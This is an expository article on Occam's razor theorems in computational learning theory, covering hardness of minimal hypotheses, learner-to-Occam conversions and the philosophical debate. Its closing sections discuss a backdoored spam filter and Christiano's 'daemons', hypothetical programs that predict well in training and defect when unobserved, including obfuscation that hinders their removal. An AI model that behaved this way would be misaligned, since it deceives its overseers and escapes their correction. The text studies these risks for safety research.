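If the whole rule is already known as a DFA, a standard polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest DFA that accepts exactly the same strings. Pitt and Warmuth explain why a learner can't solve its own problem this way. It could minimize a DFA that accepts only the positive examples, but a much smaller DFA might fit the sample by also accepting some unseen strings. The learner has to decide how to label all the unseen strings, and its choice determines how small the hypothesis can be.

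Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yakov Barzdin gave a polynomial-time method for samples that contain *all* strings up to some length. Dana Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of those strings is missing.

The same contrast appears for formulas in disjunctive normal form, or *DNF formulas*, which join conjunctions with "or", like the filter with three scam patterns. Their size here is the number of conjunctions. Chalermsook and colleagues give a new proof that, for a sample of N bits, approximating the smallest consistent formula within a factor of N^(1−ε) is NP-hard. An efficient learner can therefore hardly improve on writing one conjunction for each blocked message.

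If the learner instead has a *truth table*, which gives the correct label for all 2^n possible messages, greedy set cover works again. There are 3^n conjunctions, fewer than the square of the table's length, so an algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. It keeps only the conjunctions that match no delivered message, and each of these covers the blocked messages that satisfy it. The resulting formula is larger than the minimum by at most a factor on the order of log N, where N = 2^n is now the length of the table. For 30 features this factor is about 21. Allender and colleagues also prove that, for some constant γ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of (log N)^γ of the minimum, assuming that some problems in NP take longer than quasipolynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial. Vitaly Feldman proved a similar limit assuming only P ≠ NP.

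### Circuits

A *circuit* computes a label with a network of gates that each take the "and", "or" or "not" of inputs or earlier results. It can reuse results, so it may be much smaller than any DNF formula for the same rule.

As of 2026, nobody had shown that finding the smallest circuit for a complete truth table is NP-hard, despite nearly fifty years of trying (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*). Allender, Ilango and Vafa explain one obstacle in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (2021). A proof of the usual kind would also establish that some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient error-free randomized algorithm. Most researchers believe this is true, but nobody knows how to prove it.

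Cryptography nevertheless provides good evidence that the problem is hard. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, small circuits can produce truth tables that look random to any efficient test. Almost all truly random tables require enormous circuits, so an efficient method for estimating circuit size would distinguish the two kinds of table, which contradicts the assumption. *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems* (Allender and Hirahara) shows that this applies even to extremely rough estimates. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can approximate the minimum circuit size within a factor of N^(1−o(1)), which is close to the table's length N. The paper also shows that, under the same assumption, finding such a rough estimate is *not* NP-hard, so the problem appears to be of intermediate difficulty.

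Shuichi Hirahara used a randomized translation from other problems to prove NP-hardness for tables with blank entries, where the circuit may give either label. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* that his result rules out only approximation factors of the form N^(o(1)), which grow more slowly than any fixed power of N. It therefore leaves far more room for approximation than the results for automata do.

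In July 2026, Cavalar and colleagues obtained a much larger gap for *monotone* circuits, which have no "not" gates. The input is a list of labeled examples with N bits in total, as in ordinary learning. They proved that approximating the smallest consistent monotone circuit within a factor of N^(1−ε) takes time at least N^(c · log N) for some constant c > 0, if the randomized exponential-time hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT (deciding whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each), including randomized ones, needs time exponential in the number of variables.

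In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(n · log log n / √(log n)), up to a constant in the exponent. Because the algorithm is deterministic, it also refutes the randomized version of the hypothesis, so the premise of Cavalar and colleagues' theorem is false.

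But much of their conclusion can still hold under a weaker assumption. Their construction turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a sample whose size is roughly exponential in √n. A polynomial-time approximation for monotone circuits would therefore solve 3-SAT in time exponential in √n, far faster than the October algorithm. If no algorithm is that fast, no polynomial-time learner can get within N^(1−ε) of the minimum.

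The refutation does not affect the results for automata and DNF formulas that assume only P ≠ NP. That assumption is still unproved, and Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's solutions to 372 other open problems brought it no closer to being settled.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) states that under cryptographic conjectures, no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary circuits of polynomial size. An efficient Occam algorithm for these circuits would be an efficient PAC learner, so under the same conjectures no such algorithm can exist, however much slack its α and β allow. A learner may still find small circuits for particular tasks or more restricted kinds of circuit, but no efficient method can guarantee a nearly smallest circuit for every sample.

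## Whether every efficient learner can be made an Occam algorithm

The Occam's razor theorem shows that a method for finding short consistent hypotheses is sufficient for efficient learning, but not that it is necessary. A PAC learner may output long hypotheses and even mislabel some examples in its own sample, so efficient algorithms might be able to learn some rules that they can't compress. In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt (1992) ruled this out for many natural classes by turning any efficient PAC learner for such a class into an Occam algorithm. The Occam algorithm runs the learner on draws from a fixed sample, then corrects any mistakes the resulting hypothesis makes on that sample.

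### Exception lists

To correct the mistakes, we need a way to change a rule's label on a few chosen instances. A class of rules is *closed under exception lists* if some algorithm can take any rule c in the class and any finite set E of instances, and write a rule in the class that disagrees with c on every instance in E and agrees with c everywhere else. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in n, in the size of c and in the number of instances in E. The same polynomial limits the size of the new rule, because an algorithm can't write more symbols than it has steps.

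Keinath-Esmail lists decision lists, decision trees, Boolean formulas, Boolean circuits, finite automata over a fixed alphabet and arbitrary programs among the classes with this property. If a formula blocks a message it should deliver, we can add "and not exactly this message", which takes n literals. If it delivers a message it should block, we add "or exactly this message". A decision list gives the label attached to the first test that succeeds, so a test for the exceptional message can go at the top. A finite automaton needs new states only for the prefixes of the exceptional strings. It stays in these states as long as the input so far is one of those prefixes, then moves to the state the old automaton would have reached.

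Conjunctions are not closed under exception lists. With 30 binary features, "unknown sender and link" blocks 2^28 messages. A filter that made an exception for one of them would block 2^28 − 1 messages, which no conjunction can do, because the number of messages that satisfy a conjunction is always zero or a power of two.

### Running a learner on its own sample

Suppose that L is an efficient PAC learner for a class closed under exception lists, and that we have m labeled examples. Whenever L draws an example, Board and Pitt's construction supplies one of the m, chosen uniformly at random. L's guarantee holds for every distribution, including this one, where a hypothesis's error is the fraction of the m examples that it mislabels. With probability at least 1 − δ, L therefore outputs a hypothesis that mislabels at most εm of them. We can find these by checking every example, then add an exception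 list that reverses the hypothesis's labels on them, so that the patched hypothesis fits the whole sample.

Its size depends on ε, which we can choose. If ε is below 1/m, L can't make any mistakes on the sample, because a single one would already be an error of 1/m. But L's hypotheses may become longer as ε shrinks. Since L's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, they take at most A · (1/ε)^k bits, where k is a constant and A depends on n, δ and the size of the target. For ε just below 1/m this limit is about A · m^k, which may be longer than the data. A larger ε gives a shorter hypothesis but a longer exception list. Board and Pitt choose

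ε = m^(−1/(k+1)),

which makes (1/ε)^k equal to εm. The number of exceptions is then at most

εm = m^(k/(k+1)),

and L's own hypothesis takes at most A · m^(k/(k+1)) bits. The exponent is below 1 for every k, so both parts grow more slowly than m.

For example, suppose a learner of filters with 40 features needs 1/ε² examples to reach error ε with 99% probability, and outputs a program of at most 1/ε² bits. Here k = 2 and ε = m^(−1/3). Each exception takes 40 bits, one for each feature of the message. The table gives the upper limits, excluding the fixed number of bits for the instruction "if the message is on the list, reverse the answer".

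| Examples | ε | Learner's program | Exceptions | Patched program | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 bits | 100 | 4,100 bits | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 410,000 bits | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 million bits | 1 million | 41 million bits | 0.041 |

With 1,000 examples, the patched program may be longer than the list of labels it reproduces. With a million, it needs less than half a bit per label, while a lookup table needs 41 bits per example at every sample size. If k is larger, compression starts at a larger sample size. For k = 9, ε only falls to 0.1 at ten billion examples.

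### What each exception may cost

In this example, each exception adds 40 bits, regardless of the length of the learner's program. Closure under exception lists doesn't guarantee this, because it also allows the patched rule's size to be the *product* of the original size and the number of exceptions. For a million examples, that product would be 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million bits, while the lookup table takes only 41 million.

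*Strong closure* excludes this. For a rule of size t and r exceptions, it limits the size of the patched rule to

p(n, t, log r) + q(n, log t, log r) · r,

where p and q are polynomials. Patching may enlarge the original rule by a polynomial once, but the cost of each further exception can depend on t only through its logarithm. Formulas and automata meet this condition, as the constructions above show.

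DNF formulas may not be strongly closed. If a formula blocks all messages and we want it to deliver just one, it needs n conjunctions, one for each feature in which a message can differ from the exception. If a formula has t conjunctions that all match the exception, each may have to be split in this way. Mubayi, Turán and Zhao (2006), in *The DNF exception problem*, proved that for large n, a single exception can force some formulas to grow from t conjunctions to nearly nt/4. For r exceptions, a simple efficient method needs at most ntr conjunctions. They improved this bound by a factor of about log r / log n, but it still contains the product of t and r. Board and Pitt implicitly conjectured that DNF formulas are not strongly closed, and Mubayi and colleagues left the question open.

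For DNF, the answer may not matter much, because there may be no learner to convert. As Mubayi and colleagues note, other researchers proved in 2004 that no efficient learner can PAC learn DNF formulas with hypotheses that are also DNF formulas, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Strong closure matters only when size means length. Board and Pitt showed that if a class of rules has VC dimension d, then changing up to l labels of each rule gives a class with VC dimension at most about d + l, apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the changed rules, so ordinary closure is enough for the VC version of the theorem.

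### Removing the dependence on δ

Board and Pitt's construction doesn't quite match Blumer and colleagues' definition, in which the algorithm receives only the sample and the size limit doesn't depend on δ. Board and Pitt's algorithm also receives the target's size s and the permitted failure probability δ, and its size limit may grow with 1/δ. If the limit is proportional to 1/δ, for example, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the limit 10,000 times larger. Keinath-Esmail points out that later work on automata, decision trees and data prefetching relied on the equivalence although nobody had proved it for the standard definition.

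Keinath-Esmail's solution replaces both inputs with a single number y, which the algorithm computes from the sample size. It sets the target size to y and the failure probability to 1/y, and chooses y about as large as possible while keeping L's worst-case running time below m steps. If the sample is large enough, y is at least s + 1/δ. L then prepares for a target at least as large as the real one and a failure probability at least as small as required. The rest of Board and Pitt's proof gives a limit on the VC dimension of the form

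(polynomial in n and y) · m^(1 − 1/(k+1)²).

For k = 2 the exponent is 8/9, compared with 2/3 in the length calculation, because the proof has to account for the logarithmic factor. Keinath-Esmail then argues that y and s are polynomially related, so s can replace y in the limit, which removes δ.

This last step is doubtful for very large samples. Since y depends on m, it keeps growing with the sample even when the target stays the same, and a polynomial in y may cancel the compression. The algorithm can remove δ more directly by counting mistakes on the sample. It can run L with δ = 1/2 and, if the hypothesis mislabels more than εm examples, run L again with new random draws. The chance that 20 runs all fail is below one in a million, and the size limit is still the one for δ = 1/2. If the algorithm doesn't know s, it can try 1, 2, 4 and so on, with 20 runs for each, until one succeeds.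 It will almost certainly stop before its guess reaches 2s. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) describes a similar method by Haussler and colleagues, which runs a learner repeatedly with a failure probability of 1/2 and keeps the hypothesis that does best on a test sample.

### Learning as compression

So a class with suitable exception lists is efficiently PAC learnable exactly when an efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest consistent hypothesis in the weak sense that the Occam definition requires. Board and Pitt interpret this as an equivalence between learning and data compression.

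The equivalence lets researchers turn limits on compression into limits on learning. Chalermsook and colleagues combined it with their result that efficient algorithms can't find nearly smallest automata to show that no efficient algorithm can PAC learn finite automata with automata as hypotheses, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions, either from cryptography or about average-case difficulty, but they also covered learners whose hypotheses aren't automata.

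The equivalence doesn't imply that a PAC learner's raw output is small. In the table, the learner's program for a million examples has at most 10,000 bits because we allowed an error of 1%. To fit the whole sample without an exception list, ε would have to be below one in a million, and the program could take a trillion bits. Keinath-Esmail shows that with Board and Pitt's choice of ε, every efficient PAC learner is an "approximate" Occam algorithm, meaning that its raw hypothesis grows more slowly than m but may mislabel an ε share of the sample. Even then, the hypothesis is small only compared with the data. If the target is a conjunction, which fits into 80 bits, the patched program for a million examples may still be more than 5,000 times as long.

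It also does not follow that Occam algorithms learn best. The learner in the example needs 10,000 examples for an error of 1%. Its patched version has a size limit of 41 · m^(2/3) bits, and for that limit the Occam's razor theorem requires about 23 billion examples to guarantee the same accuracy. The patches don't reduce accuracy, since they only replace wrong labels with correct ones. The guarantee is much weaker because it depends only on the length of the hypothesis, not on how the learner found it. Patching can just as easily replace correct labels with wrong ones, and so add unwanted behavior.

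### Converting learners without exception lists

Li and colleagues found a different conversion, which uses a majority vote instead of an exception list. With 10,000 examples, it first runs the learner on the sample with ε = 0.005, so the first hypothesis makes at most 50 mistakes. For the second run, it raises the probability of each example the first hypothesis mislabeled to 0.005. A second hypothesis with error below 0.005 must label all of those examples correctly, and it mislabels at most 66 others. The third run uses only the examples that the first or second hypothesis mislabeled. There are at most 116 of these, so each has a probability of at least 1/116, or about 0.0086, and the third hypothesis must label all of them correctly. At most one of the three hypotheses mislabels any given example, so their majority vote fits the whole sample.

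This conversion requires a class in which the majority vote of three rules is also a rule in the class, and of reasonable size. Li and colleagues give circuits of weighted-threshold gates as an example, and state that this class is not closed under exceptions in the encoding they use. Some other classes nearly meet the requirement. If three DNF formulas have at most k literals in each conjunction, their majority vote may need conjunctions of 2k literals, so the compressed rule belongs to a slightly richer language. Li and colleagues left open whether a converse holds without such closure conditions.

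If a learner is deterministic, the examples it receives determine its hypothesis, so a list of those examples describes the hypothesis, however long the hypothesis itself is. Such descriptions help when rules contain real numbers. Suppose a filter blocks every message longer than some threshold. Whatever number of bits we allow for the threshold, two messages in the sample may be too close in length for that many bits to specify a threshold between them. But "the length of the longest delivered message" always works and refers to a single example. *List Sample Compression and Uniform Convergence* (2024) calls the bit-based version of Occam's razor sound but not complete. Short descriptions in bits imply generalization, but some learnable classes don't have them.

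If hypotheses may take any form that a computer can evaluate quickly, no closure condition is needed. Schapire proved this for every efficiently learnable class with a method now called *boosting*. It trains a first hypothesis, then a second on a mixture of examples chosen so that the first is right only half the time, and a third on examples where the first two disagree. If each errs with probability at most *a* on its own distribution, their majority vote errs with probability at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³ on the original one. The method can then combine three such votes in the same way, and so on.

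Starting from an error of 25%, five levels of voting reduce the error to about 0.00006%, which is less than one in a million. A vote built from at most 3^5 = 243 hypotheses therefore fits every example in a sample of a million. For a billion examples, six levels and 729 hypotheses are enough. The basic learner only needs to reach 25% error, so its hypotheses don't grow with the sample. The size of the whole vote is polynomial in n, s and log m. When instances are strings of n bits, there are at most 2^n different examples, so log m is at most n and the size limit depends only on n and s.

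However, the nested vote usually doesn't belong to the class that the learner started with. Schapire's example is the class of DNF formulas with a fixed number of conjunctions, such as two. An efficient algorithm can always find a formula in this class that does slightly better than guessing. But under the same assumption as in Pitt and Valiant's result on three-pattern rules, no efficient algorithm can always find an accurate one.

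## Whether simplicity or counting does the work

The Occam's razor theorem links efficient learning to compression, and Kearns and Vazirani write that it provides a "formal justification" of Occam's razor, at least in the restricted setting of PAC learning. Critics object that simplicity plays no part in the proof. In their view, short hypotheses generalize because there are few of them, and any other equally small set of hypotheses would generalize as well.

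### Pearl and Herrmann

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, nine years before the theorem. He considered a language for writing hypotheses and kept only those below some level of complexity. Lowering that level leaves fewer hypotheses, which makes a good fit to the data stronger evidence about new cases. But Pearl adds that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", in a passage that the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2024) quotes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. An arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

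In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann developed this idea into an argument against the usual interpretation of the theorem. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. The proof uses an Occam algorithm's size limit only to bound the number of hypotheses it might output. Call this number C.
2. Any other set of C hypotheses therefore gives the same guarantee, as long as the learner can always find one in the set that fits the sample.
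3. One such set contains the C *most complex* hypotheses for instances of n bits. An "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which picks a consistent hypothesis from this set, needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm.
4. If the original theorem justified a preference for simple hypotheses, the parallel theorem would justify a preference for complex ones. These preferences contradict each other, so neither theorem justifies either.

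The condition in step 2 is demanding because the learner doesn't know the target, so it can't check that the set contains the target or anything like it. Herrmann argues that both theorems need an unstated assumption, a "similarity property" of the hypothesis spaces, which guarantees that the learner can output something approximately correct. On this view, the theorems' conclusions depend mostly on that assumption. The two theorems don't conflict, because both apply when a learner can restrict its search to a small enough set and still find a good hypothesis there.

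Herrmann also objects that the theorem shows only that Occam algorithms are PAC learners, and that it would be more informative to prove the converse, that learnable classes must have Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Board and Pitt proved the converse for many classes, but they don't think this supports the razor either, because the existence of an Occam algorithm for a class doesn't make it better than other learners for that class.

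### Rules with enormous serial numbers

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), gives an example that doesn't depend on finding the most complex hypotheses. He numbers all possible rules, shorter ones first, and has a learner with m examples consider only the rules numbered p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than m.

For m = 1,000 there are 168 such primes, so the learner has 168 candidates. A rule with an error above 1% has less than a 1 in 23,000 chance of fitting all 1,000 examples, so the chance that any of the 168 candidates is such a rule and fits them all is below 1%. If the learner finds a consistent rule on its list, it gets the same guarantee from 1,000 examples that a 100-bit size limit gives from about 7,400. Yet most of these rules are extremely long. The serial number for p = 7 takes about 2.3 million bits to write down. For p =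 997, the number of bits is itself a number with almost 3,000 digits.

Shalizi concludes that it is "the restriction of the search space which really does all the work". Simple rules help the proof because they are scarce, and an equally sparse random set of serial numbers would work too.

Ming Li, who helped restate the theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, answers arguments of this kind in a 2024 mailing-list thread started by Gabriel Leuenberger, *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*. Li writes that if a method favors a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because there are few of them. The rule for p = 997 does have a very short description, "rule number 997^(997^997)".

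This answer works well for the primes, which a short program can list, but it is less convincing for Shalizi's random set. We can describe a rule in that set briefly by its position on a list of the set's members, but the list itself may take many bits to describe. We could treat the list as part of the language, but then "simple" would mean little more than "belonging to a small set that someone chose in advance", which is close to what Pearl said.

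Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor is supposed to lead us to the truth, while the theorem is about prediction. Li's answer doesn't address this objection. A model we know to be wrong may predict better than the correct one if the correct one is too complicated to fit with the available data. A defense of the razor would have to explain why choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence leads to the truth more reliably than, say, choosing the theory whose statement contains the fewest letters "e".

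### Starting from the short end

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the number of hypotheses is what matters in the proof, but deny that a learner could just as well prefer complex ones. Their first objection is that "the C most complex hypotheses" may not exist. In many languages, we can make any rule longer without changing what it does, for example by repeating a condition, so even for messages with 30 features there are infinitely many ways to write rules and no longest one. We could allow only the shortest version of each rule, but for some languages nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

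In a later comment on his note, Shalizi doubts that this is fair. He thinks Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on the representation, as Occam algorithms do. Conjunctions are an example that supports his view. If each feature may appear only once, the longest conjunctions over 30 features have 30 literals, and there are 2^30 of them. An Anti-Occam algorithm could search this set, and by the cardinality version of the theorem, 2,540 examples would be enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% probability.

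However, this algorithm would almost never have a hypothesis to output. A conjunction of 30 literals blocks exactly one possible message, so no hypothesis in the set fits a sample that contains two different blocked messages. The guarantee applies only if the learner finds a hypothesis that fits the sample.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis's second, stronger objection concerns this problem. An Occam algorithm's size limit is never below the size of the target, so the set it searches always includes the target, and the algorithm needs no similarity property. The learner doesn't have to know the target's size beforehand. It can start with the 1,801 conjunctions of at most two literals, for which about 1,200 examples are enough. If none of them fits, it can move on to the 34,281 conjunctions of at most three literals, which require about 1,500 examples, and so on. (Trying several limits requires slightly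 more data, because each attempt adds a chance of failure.) Raising the limit this way eventually brings any target into the set.

Starting with the long rules doesn't work the same way. Suppose we know that the target is longer than some length, and we include *every* longer rule so that we can't miss it. Even if we write each rule in only one way, there are 2^(2^n) rules for messages with n features, and almost all of them are long. For 30 features, the theorem then requires about 74 billion examples, although only about 1.07 billion different messages exist.

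A list like Shalizi's avoids these numbers, but people would choose it only if they already had reason to think the target was on it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis illustrate this with their own list, which combines a special sequence of primes with digits of the Riemann zeta function. A learner using this list would do very well on targets in the list, but nobody would use it for any others.

Their argument establishes less than it may seem to, as they partly acknowledge. Length is a convenient way to order the search, but any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could also do it. The order also depends on the language, so a target that is long in the chosen language still requires a lot of data. If every possible target is equally likely, a preference for short rules has no advantage. For any message outside the sample, exactly half of the rules that fit the sample would block it,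 so no learner can do better than guess. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. A preference for short rules helps only when the targets people care about tend to be short in the language they use.

### Simple classes instead of simple rules

Sterkenburg accepts Pearl's point about individual hypotheses, but defends a preference for simple *classes* of hypotheses. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, which is low when the class can fit few patterns. Rewriting the hypotheses in another language doesn't change the VC dimension.

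This measure does not always match ordinary ideas of simplicity. The sine curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, but varying it lets the class fit arbitrarily large sets of labeled points, so its VC dimension is infinite. A class of just a few very long rules, by contrast, has a low VC dimension.

Sterkenburg gives a means-ends argument. Suppose we want a learner that, for every distribution, probably finds a hypothesis almost as good as the best in its class. A central theorem of statistical learning theory shows that this is possible only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and that a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Someone who wants the guarantee therefore has a reason to express what they already know as a class with the lowest VC dimension they can.

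How far designers should restrict a hypothesis class also depends on what they already know. A class whose only member is "deliver everything" has a VC dimension of 0, and a learner always finds its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be terrible. The guarantee is relative to the class, and we can't use the theory to determine which classes contain good hypotheses.

Often nobody knows enough to choose one small class. Sterkenburg's 2025 follow-up, subtitled *Regularization*, therefore considers a learner that searches a sequence of classes and adds a penalty to each hypothesis's error on the sample. The penalty is higher for classes with a higher VC dimension, so the learner chooses a hypothesis from a more complex class only if its better fit outweighs the added penalty.

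One of his examples has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis is already in the 25th class, the penalized search has a bound on its excess error a little over half as large as that of an unpenalized search of the largest class. If the best hypothesis appears only in the 100th class, the penalized search's bound is about 2% larger. The penalty makes sense even for someone who doesn't believe that the truth is simple, because the learner gains a lot if a simple class is good enough and loses little otherwise. The error on the sample is also a better indication of the true error for classes early in the sequence, which helps reveal when they aren't good enough.

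This argument supports a kind of simplicity, but it doesn't restore the preference for short hypotheses that Herrmann attacks. The penalty for a rule depends on the class in which it appears, not on its length. People choose the sequence of classes before they see the data, and they may put a class with one very long rule first.

### What the guarantee covers

These authors all accept the theorem. They agree that the learner needs a sufficiently small set of hypotheses that is fixed before the data arrive and contains a good one. They also agree that the theorem doesn't show that short hypotheses are more likely to be true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis even call the original paper's remarks about Occam's razor "decorative prose". The remaining disagreement is about whether a policy of starting with small sets and enlarging them as needed counts as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg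 thinks a version of it does, while Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider it useful in practice but no evidence that simpler hypotheses are true.

The points on which they agree matter more for excluding unwanted behavior. The proof shows only that hypotheses with an error above ε are unlikely to fit the sample. It addresses no other property of a hypothesis, so it doesn't show what a short hypothesis that fits the sample contains.

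We can show this with Herrmann's method. Suppose we add the instruction "deliver any message that contains the phrase *blue heron*" to each of the 2^100 filters of 100 bits, and that this phrase never occurs in mail from D. The new set has no more hypotheses than the old one, and each filter has the same error as before. If one of the original filters was the target, its altered version still fits every sample. The same 7,392 examples are therefore enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 99% probability, but every filter in the new set has a backdoor for scammers. The counting proof works for both sets, so it can't show that a filter from the original set has no backdoor.

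More data from D would not help, because a filter whose only fault never appears under D has zero error and will fit any sample from D. The 99% also does not describe the particular filter that the learner outputs. Sterkenburg notes that guarantees of this kind apply before the sample is drawn, and that afterwards we can conclude from them only that a reliable method selected the hypothesis.

The extra instruction makes the altered filters longer than the originals, a difference the proof ignores. Any argument that small hypotheses exclude such a backdoor has to show that the size limit leaves no room for this extra length.

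## Does the smallest solution exclude unwanted behavior?

A minimum consistent hypothesis cannot contain the *blue heron* backdoor. Suppose the instruction takes 60 bits, so adding it to a 100-bit filter makes a 160-bit one. The phrase never occurs in the sample, so both filters label every message in the sample the same way. If the longer filter fits the sample, the shorter one does too. The longer filter is therefore not a minimum, and a learner that always outputs a minimum will never output it.

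### The removal argument

This reasoning doesn't depend on filters or bits. Call a hypothesis or circuit a *solution* if it performs a task to the required standard. Suppose that for every solution with a certain behavior, a smaller solution exists. Then no smallest solution has the behavior, because nothing is smaller than a smallest solution. We can call this the *removal argument*, since the obvious way to get a smaller solution is to remove the behavior. It has four premises:

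- The behavior is removable, so what remains still performs the task.
- Removing it saves something.
- The saving is in the quantity that the learner minimizes, such as bits, gates or steps.
- The learner outputs an exact minimum.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion is much stronger than a PAC guarantee, because it excludes the behavior however rare its trigger is and still applies if the distribution of messages changes later. One premise is that the solution is exactly the smallest, which Occam algorithms don't guarantee. The other premises can fail too, and then even the smallest solution may have the behavior.

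### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

Much of the debate about these premises goes back to *Open question* (2018), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a more elaborate behavior than a backdoor. Suppose we search for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and use it to predict the future. The search might find what Christiano calls a *daemon*, a program that plans to achieve its own goals and predicts well only to stay in use. Under other conditions, it might output whatever serves those goals. This is a form of *deceptive behavior*, performing well in training while acting against the task's purpose under other conditions.

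Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight, however long they take to run. Even a short program can do a lot of planning if its running time is unlimited. He suspected that the problem disappears if we select only for efficient computation, and asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that performs a task can be a daemon. This *minimal circuit* has the fewest gates of any circuit that performs the task to a required standard, such as predicting Christiano's own behavior with a certain accuracy.

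Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in skips this reasoning, so it is smaller and can never arrive at "no". His second version of the intuition was that some part of the daemon must do the predicting, and that we could use that part alone as a smaller circuit.

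Turning this into a proof is hard, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. Christiano expected better definitions to come out of work on the problem. A more technical obstacle is that someone could use cryptography to *obfuscate* a daemon, scrambling its circuit so that nobody can tell which gates do what. The natural proof would give a procedure for turning any daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same task. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure can do this for an obfuscated daemon, which rules out most of the obvious strategies.

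However, obfuscation doesn't show that minimal circuits can be daemons. A smaller circuit may exist even if nobody can find it, and the removal argument requires only that it exists. Scrambling a circuit also normally adds gates, so a scrambled daemon is unlikely to be the smallest solution. Obfuscation matters more to someone who hopes to make a particular circuit safe by trimming it.

### Unwanted goals that do useful work

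Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, responded to Christiano with an example from evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but working out how every action affects that would take too much computation. Humans instead want things that used to help them do so, such as tasty food and friends. A minimal circuit that had to do as well as humans in the same environments might also pursue these simpler goals directly. It would then keep pursuing them in other environments, where they may no longer help.

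Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. Suppose selection favors some result X. An *upstream* daemon pursues something that leads to X in training, while a *downstream* daemon pursues something that X leads to. If X is good nutrition, a person who eats fruit because it tastes sweet is like an upstream daemon. An athlete who dislikes fruit but eats it to win a race is like a downstream daemon, and may stop eating it after the race.

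Christiano acknowledged that the removal argument plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. We can replace the athlete's reasoning about the race with the instruction "eat fruit" and get the same meals. But removing the other person's taste for sweetness also removes what makes them eat fruit, and an instruction that identifies nutritious food directly may be longer, in which case the unwanted goal is the shortest way to do the job.

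Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely but also much easier to deal with, because developers can test the program in a wider range of situations and see where its goal leads to bad results. Testing helps less against a downstream daemon, which has a reason to behave well until it finds an opportunity to defect unnoticed. Dai was less optimistic about testing, because developers who find a failure may not know how to fix it, and less careful projects may overtake them while they try.

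An unwanted behavior can save computation even in a program that has no goals. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a program that predicts how spheres bounce in a box. If the spheres collide only with their neighbors during training, the program can save time by never checking whether distant spheres collide. With 100 spheres that each have six neighbors, it needs 300 checks instead of the 4,950 for all pairs. Its predictions fail once the spheres start to mix. Removing this fault would add 4,650 checks, so minimizing computation favors the fault. More varied training data would help here, because a program that ignores distant collisions would no longer be a solution.

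### Tasks that contain an agent

Some tasks require a circuit to reproduce an agent's behavior. For example, a circuit that predicts a skilled opponent's moves in a game may have to do much of the opponent's planning. Christiano expected that a theorem about minimal circuits would have to assume that the problem is "generic", which would exclude problems with an agent built into them, but he didn't define the term. A commenter agreed that the assumption is necessary and gave the extreme example of a circuit that simulates any computer program it is given, up to some enormous length. If the program simulates a person with plans, even the smallest circuit for this task carries out those plans in simulation.

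It's also hard to define a daemon as a circuit that plans or optimizes more than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a strong chess player who makes a random move 5% of the time. No circuit can predict the random moves, so the smallest accurate circuit doesn't imitate them. It outputs the strong move every time and therefore plays better than the player it predicts. By this definition, that harmless circuit would be a daemon.

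In another proposed counterexample, the task is to predict Paul's answer to a question after he thinks for n steps, where n is at most ten. One solution chains ten copies of a simulator, each of which advances Paul's thinking by one step, and uses a selector to output the result of copy n. If the simulator takes a million gates and answers are 1,000 bits long, the selector adds about 19,000 gates. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always outputs the result of the tenth copy.

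This smaller circuit is accurate in training if Paul leaves his answer unchanged during the extra steps whenever a question might come from training. If he can recognize that a question comes from outside training, he can use the extra steps to plan and then give whatever answer serves his goals.

Someone objected that a single simulator would then be enough. If the tenth result is correct for every n, including n = 1, Paul's answer never changes after the first step. The objection is right about the original example, but we can fix the example by letting n depend on the question. Suppose hard questions always come with n = 10 and easy ones with n = 1. The hard questions then require all ten copies, and Paul has nine steps left over on the easy ones.

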